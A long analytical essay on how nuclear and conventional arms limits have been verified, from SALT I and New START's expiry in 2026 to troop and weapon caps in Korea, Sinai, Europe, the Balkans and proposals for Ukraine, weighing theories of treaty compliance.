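Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements, known as SALT I, in May 1972. One of these, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for five years and capped the number of launch tubes on missile submarines. Each side could count both by satellite, since crews need months to dig a silo and a submarine has to leave its building hall. The agreement did not limit missiles in warehouses, which could not be counted that way. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them. This monitoring exposed almost nothing more about either side, because the satellites were already overhead.

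Soviet secrecy still affected the result. The Soviet Union never supplied figures for its own forces, so the usual figure of 1,618 Soviet ICBM launchers was an American count. The United States had 1,054. During the talks, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his delegation.

The number of launchers was a fair measure of destructive power only while each missile could hit just one target. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to send warheads to several targets. That spring each side proposed a MIRV ban that the other was almost sure to refuse. The American proposal required inspectors to check missiles on the ground. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which American engineers had nearly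 finished and Soviet engineers had barely begun.

The United States then put Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each into 550 silos, and Poseidon missiles with about ten each into 496 submarine tubes. The number of these launchers stayed at 1,046, but their missiles could now hit roughly 6,600 separate targets. The Soviet Union began doing the same in the mid-1970s, and the 308 silos for its largest missile could eventually hold 3,080 warheads. Both countries had substituted additional warheads for additional launchers on a huge scale without breaking any rule.

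SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with the problem by using a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if it carried only one. The rule relied on tests because the other side could observe them from outside the country but could not see inside a missile's nose cone. The treaty capped missiles with multiple warheads and bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles at a combined 1,320 per side. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Senate did not ratify the treaty, but both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

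### What START I added

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, was signed in July 1991 and took effect in December 1994. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying a total of 6,000 warheads. The treaty counted each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, ten for the largest Soviet type. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that multiplying launchers by these numbers gave an upper limit on warheads but not necessarily the true total. The rule for bombers was looser. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, and most American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten although they could carry twenty. Negotiators accepted this partly because bombers take hours to arrive and are poor weapons for a surprise attack.

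The monitoring went far beyond SALT's. The two governments exchanged baseline declarations that listed their missiles, launchers and bombers by type and location, and notified each other when these moved or changed status. The treaty allowed twelve kinds of on-site inspection. With limited exceptions, it also required each side to share telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a flight test.

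Satellites could miss mobile missiles because they moved, so START I also placed American monitors permanently at the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, where they had worked since 1988 under the INF Treaty. They checked vehicles large enough to hold a missile. The stock at any date should then equal the baseline, plus the missiles that had left the factory, minus those the owner had destroyed or fired. Soviet monitors had similar rights at a plant in Utah. On request, crews at mobile-missile bases would also open the sliding roofs of their garages so that satellites could count the launchers inside.

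Most of this monitoring ended when START I expired in December 2009. Its successor took effect fourteen months later.

### New START and the bomber that counted as one

New START gave both sides until February 2018 to meet limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The last limit was meant to lengthen breakout time, since a country with hundreds of empty silos could fill them quickly. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, but each carried a unique identifying number and had to stay at declared sites away from the launchers.

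The negotiators gave up permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. In exchange for this looser control of missiles, the treaty counted warheads more strictly. Each side declared the actual number on each missile, and inspectors could check it.

Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight at places that held only non-deployed equipment. At a missile base the inspectors chose one missile, and the host opened it and showed them the re-entry vehicles, each of which holds a single warhead. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as the inspectors could still count them. This came close to solving Coe and Vaynman's problem for warhead counts, since the inspectors learned how many warheads the missile carried but very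 little about their design.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If Russia had put one extra warhead on 50 of 500 deployed missiles, ten inspections would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles. The 50 extra warheads would have exceeded a limit of 1,550 by about 3%. The inspections could easily miss a few extra warheads, but they made overloading many missiles risky.

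Bombers were different. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard them, so an inspector at an air base would have found nothing to count. The parties agreed, in the Arms Control Association's word "arbitrarily", that each bomber would count as one warhead. In September 2022 the United States declared 33 B-52H and 10 B-2 bombers as deployed, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. They added 43 to its warhead total. A B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles and a B-2 up to 16 nuclear bombs, so the real capacity was

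(33 × 20) + (10 × 16) = 820 weapons

That is 777 more than the treaty counted, and more than half of the 1,550 cap. The United States could have loaded every one of them without exceeding the cap.

The United States and Russia also disagreed about weapons that the United States had removed from the count. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, repeats Moscow's complaint that the United States met its limits in 2018 only by excluding 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers that it described as converted. Moscow also objected to the reclassification of four silos, which put the United States 101 over the limit by the Russian count. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, converting a bomber involved removing a switch and a connection box, fitting a plate and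 capping some wires. The two governments agreed about the hardware but disagreed about how hard a conversion had to be to undo before a weapon stopped counting.

### Six years without inspectors

In the treaty's first nine years the two countries carried out more than 300 inspections. They agreed to suspend inspections in early 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it by five years, as its text allowed. The two countries kept exchanging data and notifications, but inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling.

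Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START altogether. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that his conditions for resuming it were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into the talks. Russia ended its data exchanges and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in response. But Putin said Russia would keep to the numerical limits.

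Nobody outside Russia could then check that promise on the ground. In January 2025 the US State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It also said, with high confidence, that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgement rested on national technical means. In its last full declaration, in September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the cap, so a routine change of missiles on a submarine could have put it over. A small excess in 2024 would therefore be weak evidence that Russia had decided to cheat, and it would not have mattered under the standard of effective verification.

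A State Department report in January 2026 again found no significant excess, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Donald Trump nonetheless wrote in February that the treaty "is being grossly violated." He was right if he meant the rules on inspections and data exchanges, which the American government had already declared breached, but his own State Department did not support the claim for the warhead limit.

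In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, told senators that accepting would gain time and warned that Russia might win a race to load more warheads. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes late talks in Abu Dhabi about an informal six-month arrangement, but no agreement was made public. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic forces without treaty limits for the first time since 1972.

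### How much each side could add, and what it has done

Both countries' missiles had been carrying fewer warheads than they could hold, partly to stay within the limits. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each side could put back.

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | About 400 more, over several years | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more in practice, 800 to 900 at most, over many months | 200 to 300 more |
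| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, in days or weeks | Hundreds of weapons, relatively quickly |

At most, both deployed arsenals would nearly double, which the federation considers highly unlikely. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, also thinks the two countries could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) puts the possible Russian increase lower, at up to 60%. All of these estimates overstate what the end of New START changed, because the fastest additions are to bombers, and the treaty never limited how many weapons a bomber carried.

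Fully loading missiles also has drawbacks that a warhead count doesn't show. A submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads can't fire only a few warheads, so planners prefer to vary the number on each missile. Each American submarine would have to return to port to load the extra warheads, and the Air Force is already struggling with a delayed and over-budget replacement for its ICBMs.

The United States has prepared to deploy more strategic warheads but has not announced an increase. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that the country's non-deployed nuclear capacity was available if the president ordered its use. The Air Force told TWZ that it could put multiple warheads on its Minuteman missiles and make all 76 of its B-52s nuclear-capable, including the 30 that could carry only conventional weapons at the time.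 Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reports that a Minuteman launched in a test on 3 March 2026 carried two unarmed re-entry vehicles. Minutemen in silos carry one warhead each, so the test used a configuration that the Air Force has not publicly adopted.

In 2025 Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen the closed submarine tubes after 1 March 2026. Each of the 14 submarines has four, for a total of 56, the number in Moscow's complaint. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) makes the unconfirmed claim that the Navy had begun to put more missiles on some submarines within days of the expiry. But it calls them ICBMs, which submarines do not carry, and the Arms Control Association's account from May still gives 20 missiles per boat, the number under the treaty. Even so, the funding makes Moscow's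 old complaint that the conversions were reversible look more reasonable than it did in 2018.

Russia's foreign ministry said on 4 February that neither side was bound any longer, but a week later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia's newest submarine missiles still carry four warheads each, about 448 in all. This is not independent evidence of restraint, because the estimate is based on the assumption that Russia is keeping to the limit.

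By July, Moscow was complaining about American intentions. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Washington had chosen an arms race by declining to observe the limits voluntarily, according to *Рябков* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. In an interview relayed in Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, the Russian envoy in Geneva, acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking of directly increasing warheads, though it had confirmed that it was ready to load its reserves and re-equip aircraft. Gatilov had good reason to publicise an American build-up, so his admission carries some weight.

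New American plans may mainly involve weapons that the old cap did not cover. *Pentagon plots new nuclear options for Trump* (Phillips, 2026) relays an NBC report that a classified draft strategy emphasises tactical nuclear weapons, which are for use in regional wars and were not counted under New START. DiNanno had called Russia's larger stock of them an "intolerable disadvantage". In a statement that appears alongside *Space Force Retires Aging Warning Satellites* (Bridges, 2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in October that no agreed limits remained and that the two countries each had fewer than 800 strategic launchers. Both were therefore still below the old launcher ceiling, but the number of warheads on their missiles cannot be determined from launcher totals.

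Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. As far as public sources show, neither Washington nor Moscow had announced an increase in deployed strategic warheads or accepted a new limit by December 2026.

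### Why intense verification did not preserve the treaties

These were the most thoroughly verified arms agreements by at least one measure. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. It gave a weight of 2 each to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access, and 1.5 each to whether inspections are automatic and how much of a weapon's life they cover. It gave lower weights to the inspectors' independence and provisions for national technical means.

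| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear agreement (JCPOA) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The scores came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and would change with different weights, which users can try in an online version of the index. Scores based on chosen weights are much less precise than the decimal places imply, so the gap of less than two points between START I and New START means little. The gap between the US-Russian treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, is large enough that it would remain under most reasonable weights. The index scores only what a treaty's text provides for, so New START would have received the same score in 2019, when inspectors were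 counting warheads, and in 2024, when they had been absent for four years.

The four highest-scoring agreements in the table have collapsed or expired, while the three lowest-scoring remain in force. The agreements differ in other ways, so this pattern does not show that inspection weakens treaties. The two START treaties had fixed terms, whereas the three low-scoring agreements have no end date. The Antarctic and Seabed treaties also keep weapons out of places where few governments wanted to put them.

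Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict verification of each other. If they are right, strict inspection resulted largely from the two sides' shared interest in the limits and could not be expected to replace that interest once it faded. Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 fits this explanation, since it was over Ukraine, a dispute that missile inspections could not address. Inspection also requires the host's consent, so Moscow could withhold something Washington valued while losing little itself.

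The American case against renewal was mostly that the cap did not cover China. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) approvingly quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers. DiNanno added that limits from 2010 were no longer relevant while another power was expanding its arsenal. China, which had at least 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year, refused to join any talks. Perfect inspection of Russia would not have answered these objections. But Rubio also said that Russia had flouted the treaty for years and that renewal would bind only the United States. The loss of inspections therefore weakened the case for renewal somewhat, because it gave opponents a violation to cite.

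Inspections have stopped twice, and both times the numbers of launchers and warheads stayed roughly the same. The first stoppage was the fourteen months between the two START treaties, when the United States and Russia still wanted lower limits. The second began in 2020 and continued after the treaty's other monitoring had ended. Both countries had planned their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that the limits would hold, and neither could change those plans quickly. These plans and budgets may have done more than the fear of detection to keep both countries near the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Without inspections, though, the United States could no longer say with confidence whether Russia was within that limit.

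Any new limit may have to do without inspectors. Igor Morić of Princeton University and a researcher who co-wrote the Federation of American Scientists' analysis have proposed that states cooperate to make their launchers and bombers easier to count from satellites. Kimball suggests that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their strategic launchers at present levels, which national intelligence could check. Either plan would count launchers rather than warheads, as in 1972, so both the United States and Russia could still add hundreds of warheads to their existing missiles.

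## Troops and heavy weapons in Korea, Sinai, Europe and the Balkans since 1953

Limits on troops and conventional weapons have depended on inspectors on the ground, because soldiers can't be counted from satellite images as missile silos can, and a crew can hide a tank in a shed overnight. In Korea such a limit collapsed within four years of the 1953 armistice. A treaty covering most of Europe worked for about fifteen years before Russia suspended it, while limits in the Sinai desert and the former Yugoslavia have lasted.

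Two accounts of why states keep or break treaties lead to different explanations of these cases. In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time that large changes take. They preferred discussion, information and practical help to penalties.

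George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes what a state would have done without it. If a government wants an army of 90,000, a cap of 100,000 has no depth because the government can comply without changing its plans. The further the cap falls below the size the government wants, the more it gains by cheating and the larger the penalty needed to deter it.

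If Chayes and Chayes are right, clearer wording, extra time or money should end most breaches. Their critics expect breaches mainly where obeying a limit requires sacrifice, and they argue that only a credible penalty will stop them.

### Korea: a freeze without a starting figure

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 barred reinforcement, but it gave no figures for either side's forces and did not require the commanders to declare any. The *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1953) provided that the number of soldiers a side had brought into Korea since the armistice could never exceed the number it had taken out. No more than 35,000 could arrive in a month. Each side could replace a lost or worn-out weapon only with one of the same type and effectiveness.

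A force can't grow from outside if it never receives more than it sends away, so in principle inspectors did not need to know its original size. But they did need to see every arrival and departure to maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of a monitored stock. If they had missed one trainload, every later total would have been wrong, and nobody could have corrected it without a baseline declaration. The rule also left both Korean governments free to recruit at home.

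Officers from four countries supervised the rule. The United Nations (UN) Command, the American-led force in the South, had nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China had nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Ten teams were stationed at ports of entry, five on each side, and ten mobile teams were available to investigate complaints. Each pair of countries supplied half the members of every team, and nobody could break a tie.

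*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how little the inspection teams saw in the North. They had to announce checks two hours ahead and could not examine original freight documents. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. When Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju in November 1953, he saw boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap at another.

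In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to look for jet fighters that it believed North Korea had brought to Uiju airfield in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. The team found no crates, and the base commander refused to show the flight log, which might have revealed when the fighters at the base had arrived. The four countries could not agree on a report.

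The South was more open at first, but from April 1954 the teams met similar restrictions there. In May 1956 General Robert Gard, the UN Command's senior delegate, complained that the North had filed 162 reports on weapons shipments, none of which mentioned aircraft, while his own side had filed 1,969. The UN Command was supplied from across the Pacific and would have had more shipments to report anyway, but the absence of aircraft from the North's reports is hard to explain innocently. Grafström thought effective control would take at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

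On 31 May 1956 Gard announced that the UN Command was suspending the rules that allowed the neutral teams to work in the South. North Korea and China offered to withdraw the teams temporarily if the commission could still send them out when needed. The U.S. State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* records that Britain, France and the Netherlands wanted more time to negotiate a withdrawal, but Washington refused. On 9 June the UN Command moved the last 16 neutral staff in the South to the truce village of Panmunjom, and the teams from the North arrived there by 12 June.

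The Americans defended the move as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their report to the UN that August. Jonsson considers the move a violation because the armistice allowed amendments only by mutual agreement.

The UN Command had promised to keep observing the limit on weapons, but on 21 June 1957 General H. L. Litzenberg told the northern side that the Command no longer considered itself bound by it. He set two conditions for returning to the limit, a restored military balance and northern compliance, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. A month earlier, Australia's ambassador had told American officials that it was "extremely important to prove the breach", according to the State Department's *Record of a Meeting, Department of State, Washington, May 16,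 1957* (1957). The Americans had trouble doing so because obstruction had kept inspectors from seeing and documenting a northern build-up.

American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea seven months after the renunciation. In June 1957 Washington was still withholding the Honest John rocket and the 280 mm cannon, which could both deliver nuclear warheads. Lemnitzer complained in *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, United Nations Command* (1957) that he had hoped for no restrictions at all. The White House's *Special Staff Note* (1958) says the Army received authority to send both weapons in December 1957, and the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of U.S. Deployments 1958-1991* (2019) dates the cannon's arrival to January 1958. The Federation of American Scientists' *A history of U.S. Nuclear Weapons in South Korea* (2005) says the number of warheads peaked at about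 950 in 1967 and the last were withdrawn in 1991.

Lee (2023), in *U.S. Deployment of Nuclear Weapons in 1950s South Korea*, argues that Washington expelled the inspectors to bring in nuclear weapons, which would let it pay for fewer American and South Korean troops. Money clearly mattered, but Washington's hesitation in June 1957 suggests that it had not yet decided on these weapons when it expelled the inspectors a year earlier. Lee adds that North Korea responded by building extensively underground and moving its conventional forces forward.

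Ambiguity explains little of this, since the replacement rule was clear and both sides could have obeyed it. But obeying it became harder every year, because an army that could replace a 1953 aircraft only with an equivalent one had to accept growing obsolescence, and the armistice set no end date for the rule. Fred Iklé, whom Jonsson quotes, called the neutral commission "worse than useless" to the Americans, because it could not stop a northern build-up but inhibited their response to it.

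### Sinai: permission to exceed the limits

Under the peace treaty that Egypt and Israel signed in March 1979, Israel returned the Sinai Peninsula, which it had occupied in 1967, and both countries accepted limits on forces near the border. The United Nations' *Egypt-Israel peace treaty* (1979) divides the border area into four zones.

| Zone | Maximum personnel | Weapons allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A, western Sinai | 22,000 Egyptian troops | 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces, 126 anti-aircraft guns, 480 armoured personnel vehicles |
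| B, central Sinai | 4,000 Egyptian border troops | Light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C, eastern Sinai | No Egyptian army units; civil police and international force, no number given | Light weapons for the police |
| D, the Israeli side of the border | 4,000 Israeli troops | 180 armoured personnel vehicles; no tanks or artillery |

The ban on tanks in Zone C is easier to check than the limit of 230 tanks in Zone A, because a single Egyptian tank in Zone C is a breach unless Israel has agreed to it.

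The treaty assigned the monitoring to UN troops and observers. Neither country could expel them on its own, as Egypt had done with an earlier UN force shortly before the 1967 war. The Security Council did not provide a force, so Egypt and Israel created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) under a 1981 protocol, whose text the MFO reproduces. The force began work on 25 April 1982, according to *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation* (Orion, 2016), a favourable Israeli assessment.

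The MFO runs checkpoints, patrols and observation posts, and inspects each zone at least twice a month. Either country can ask for an extra inspection, which must take place within 48 hours. A liaison officer from the inspected country accompanies the team, much as German officers accompanied the Allied commissions. The MFO reports its findings to both governments but cannot punish either.

Either country can request changes to the treaty's security arrangements, but the other must consent. The two governments also have a simpler procedure, called the Agreed Activities Mechanism, for temporary deployments. Egypt asks to send particular units and weapons into a restricted area, Israel agrees to a number, place and period, and the MFO checks the deployment against those terms instead of the treaty limits. Since September 2005 the MFO has also monitored Egyptian border guards in Zone C, next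 to Gaza. According to the MFO, Egypt and Israel amended the terms for the guards in 2007, 2018 and 2021.

Israel used this flexibility after 2011 to let Egypt send troops, armour and aircraft against Islamist insurgents. But the two governments don't publish most of their agreements. An outsider who sees an Egyptian tank near the border therefore can't tell whether it breaks the treaty, and neither government has to admit in public how far it has allowed deployments to exceed the treaty's limits.

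Recent disputes are hard to judge for the same reason. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli religious news site, reported in August 2026 that new satellite images showed Egypt developing underground military facilities in Sinai. The treaty bans all fortifications and military installations in the zones except those it specifically permits, but Israel may have approved some of the work.

*Sisi insists Egypt wants peace, while Netanyahu fears military buildup means war* (2026), from the partisan Israeli outlet World Israel News, repeats more specific complaints from a September 2025 Axios report. Israeli officials accused Egypt of lengthening runways to take fighter jets and building underground sites that might hold missiles, though Israeli intelligence had no evidence that any were there. If the accusations are true, Egypt has shortened its breakout time, and the runways themselves may be a breach,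 since only civilian airfields can be built in the zones. One official said the MFO was making fewer surveillance flights, which made the sites harder to check. Egypt denied any breach and called its deployments defensive.

Egyptians make similar accusations. Samir Farag, a retired Egyptian general, told Al Jazeera in June 2026 that new Israeli fortifications at Rafah, on the Gaza side of the border, violated the limits on Zone D. He said that Israel had removed tanks from the Rafah crossing after an earlier Egyptian complaint, and had recently complained about work on an airfield in northern Sinai. Tarek Fahmy, a political scientist in Cairo, said that Israel wanted to amend the treaty, and that Egypt refused but might revise the border arrangements if Israel withdrew from Gaza. Neither man is neutral, but both described governments that were still using the complaints procedure. Both countries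 were still in the treaty on 15 October 2026, when President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi said that Egypt would never threaten Israel.

The treaty between Egypt and Israel has lasted for more than four decades, as Chayes and Chayes would expect of a treaty that its parties can adjust. But Egypt also regained Sinai in return for the limits, and both countries receive large amounts of American military aid, which a serious breach would put at risk. The procedure for exceptions therefore works between governments that already have strong reasons to preserve the peace.

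### Europe: five ceilings and two loopholes

In November 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which was meant to make a surprise attack by massed armour impossible. It covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and set the same five ceilings on weapons for each alliance. It also limited any one country to roughly a third of the two alliances' combined total, which mainly affected the Soviet Union.

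| Equipment | Each alliance | Any one country |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Each country's inspection quota was a percentage of the number of units and sites it declared as having equipment limited by the treaty. In the 120 days after the treaty took effect, a country had to accept inspections equal to 20% of that number, to test its baseline declaration. The quota was 10% a year during the three years of reductions, 20% during a 120-day check of the results, and 15% a year after that. Inspections to watch the destruction of equipment did not count toward the quota.

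If a country with 200 such sites hid a breach at ten of them, inspectors using the permanent quota of 30 inspections a year would have had an 81% chance of visiting at least one of the ten within a year. They could use part of the quota for challenge inspections of undeclared areas of up to 65 square kilometres. The host country could refuse a challenge inspection but then had to offer some other assurance that it was complying. By the deadline of November 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

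The first loophole was that the treaty did not cover territory east of the Urals. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns there, where it did not have to destroy them. It also transferred several army divisions to coastal defence and claimed that their equipment no longer counted. NATO governments objected, and many held up ratification. In June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the coastal equipment and promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 weapons east of the Urals, roughly a quarter of what it had moved. The rest stayed outside the cap. The transfer was lawful, but it shows that negotiations can give a party time to prepare for a limit.

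The limits on the flanks caused a longer dispute. The treaty set tighter limits on tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the far north and south to prevent either side from massing forces there. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states divided its allowance, and Russia received about 6,400 tanks. It could keep only 700 tanks and 580 armoured vehicles with active units in its flank zone, which included the North Caucasus. Russia asked for the flank limits to be changed in 1993, went to war in Chechnya in December 1994, and missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting them.

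In May 1996 the other parties responded to Russia's breach by raising its limits. They agreed to shrink the flank zone and gave Russia until May 1999 to comply. In the meantime, Russia could have up to 1,800 tanks and 3,700 armoured vehicles in the original zone. Russia's lawyers could, however, point to real changes since 1990, because an internal Soviet district had become a border region with a war in it.

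The treaty still divided Europe into two alliances, one of which had dissolved. At a summit in November 1999, the parties signed an adapted version with national ceilings. NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit, while Russia said the two were separate. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in December 2007, although the treaty had rules only for withdrawal. Russia stopped accepting inspections and supplying the required data. The United States and its allies stopped sending their data to Russia in 2011.

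Russia formally withdrew from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 7 November 2023, nearly two years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO countries suspended the treaty in response. Russia had stopped taking part in monitoring while the treaty's limits were still formally in force, as it did with New START.

### The former Yugoslavia: cuts in a fixed ratio

The Dayton peace accords of December 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, required the former enemies to negotiate limits on heavy weapons. If they failed to agree within 180 days, a formula would apply automatically, so no party could escape a cap by stalling. The formula set the forces of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia and Bosnia in the ratio 5:2:2, which roughly reflected their populations. Yugoslavia could keep 75% of its existing holdings, and Croatia and Bosnia could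 each have the equivalent of 30% of those existing holdings.

The parties signed the agreement in Florence in June 1996. It used the five CFE categories but counted artillery from 75 mm calibre instead of 100 mm, so that it covered the lighter guns and mortars common in the war. Yugoslavia could have 1,025 tanks, and Croatia and Bosnia 410 each. Bosnia divided its share 2:1 between its two parts, the Bosniak-Croat Federation and the Serb-run Republika Srpska, giving them 273 and 137 tanks.

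Republika Srpska at first declared too few weapons and claimed too many exemptions, which would have spared many of its weapons from destruction. It revised its figures under international pressure. By the end of October 1997 the parties had destroyed about 6,600 heavy weapons. Meanwhile the United States was supplying tanks and artillery to the Federation, whose army had been weaker than those of its opponents. Because the limits were set as a ratio, they required Republika Srpska to reduce its arsenal while allowing the Federation to add to its own.

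The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body that includes the former Cold War rivals, organised inspections and sent foreign experts to help. The local armies gradually took over the work. Bosnia merged its rival armies in 2006, which ended the need for separate limits inside the country. Montenegro became independent that year and then joined the agreement. On 1 January 2015 Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia took full responsibility for the inspections from the OSCE.

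The early cuts support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, since the parties accepted a demanding treaty while a NATO-led force of about 60,000 troops was in Bosnia. Its commanders could confine armies to barracks and seize weapons, stronger powers than inspectors had in Korea or under the CFE Treaty. By 2015, local inspectors had taken over and the limits were much easier to meet. Former enemies wanted to join NATO or the European Union and had little money for tanks, so most of the parties had no reason to exceed the ceilings.

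### Ambiguity, capacity and the cost of compliance

The CFE Treaty is the best evidence for Chayes and Chayes's argument. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and fell behind on destroying weapons east of the Urals, and the other parties eventually accepted looser proof that the equipment was unusable. The flank limits were also based on a map that the Soviet collapse made obsolete, and more time and a new map settled the dispute over them for some years.

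Downs and his colleagues can explain why the trouble arose on the flanks. Russia easily met most of its overall ceilings because its army was shrinking, but it broke the limits in the region where it was fighting. The Korean rule also failed as it became more burdensome. Northern obstruction made the breakdown worse, but the UN Command increasingly wanted new weapons regardless of what the North was doing.

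Their argument explains Russia's 2007 suspension of the treaty less well. The numerical ceilings required little of Russia by then, so the treaty's lack of depth should have made it easy to keep. Russia suspended it over NATO enlargement, American missile defence plans and the terms for ratifying the adapted treaty. Depth may help predict whether a government stays within a numerical limit, but a government can also abandon a limit that is easy to meet in order to gain leverage in another dispute. Chayes and Chayes do not explain the suspension any better, since Russia had understood its obligations and was able to meet them.

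The limits in Sinai and the Balkans both lasted, but under different arrangements. Egypt and Israel kept revising what each could deploy, while the Balkan governments mostly kept the original ratio and lost interest in large armies. In both places, the parties also risked losing benefits outside the treaty, such as American aid or a chance of joining Western institutions. Neither account gives enough weight to these benefits, which can make a deep limit worth keeping even without a direct penalty for breaking it.

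### Caps proposed for Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine discussed limits on Ukraine's forces in the first weeks after the invasion of February 2022. In their draft of 15 April, which The New York Times published two years later, the two sides were still far apart on the numbers. Russia also wanted to limit Ukrainian missiles to a range of 40 kilometres, while Ukraine proposed 280. The talks broke down that spring without a signed treaty.

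| Proposal | Troops | Tanks | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian position, April 2022 | 85,000 | 342 | 519 |
| Ukrainian position, April 2022 | 250,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| American 28-point plan, November 2025 | 600,000 | No limit | No limit |
| European counter-proposal, November 2025 | 800,000 in peacetime | No limit | No limit |
| 20-point draft, December 2025 | 800,000 in peacetime | No limit | No limit |

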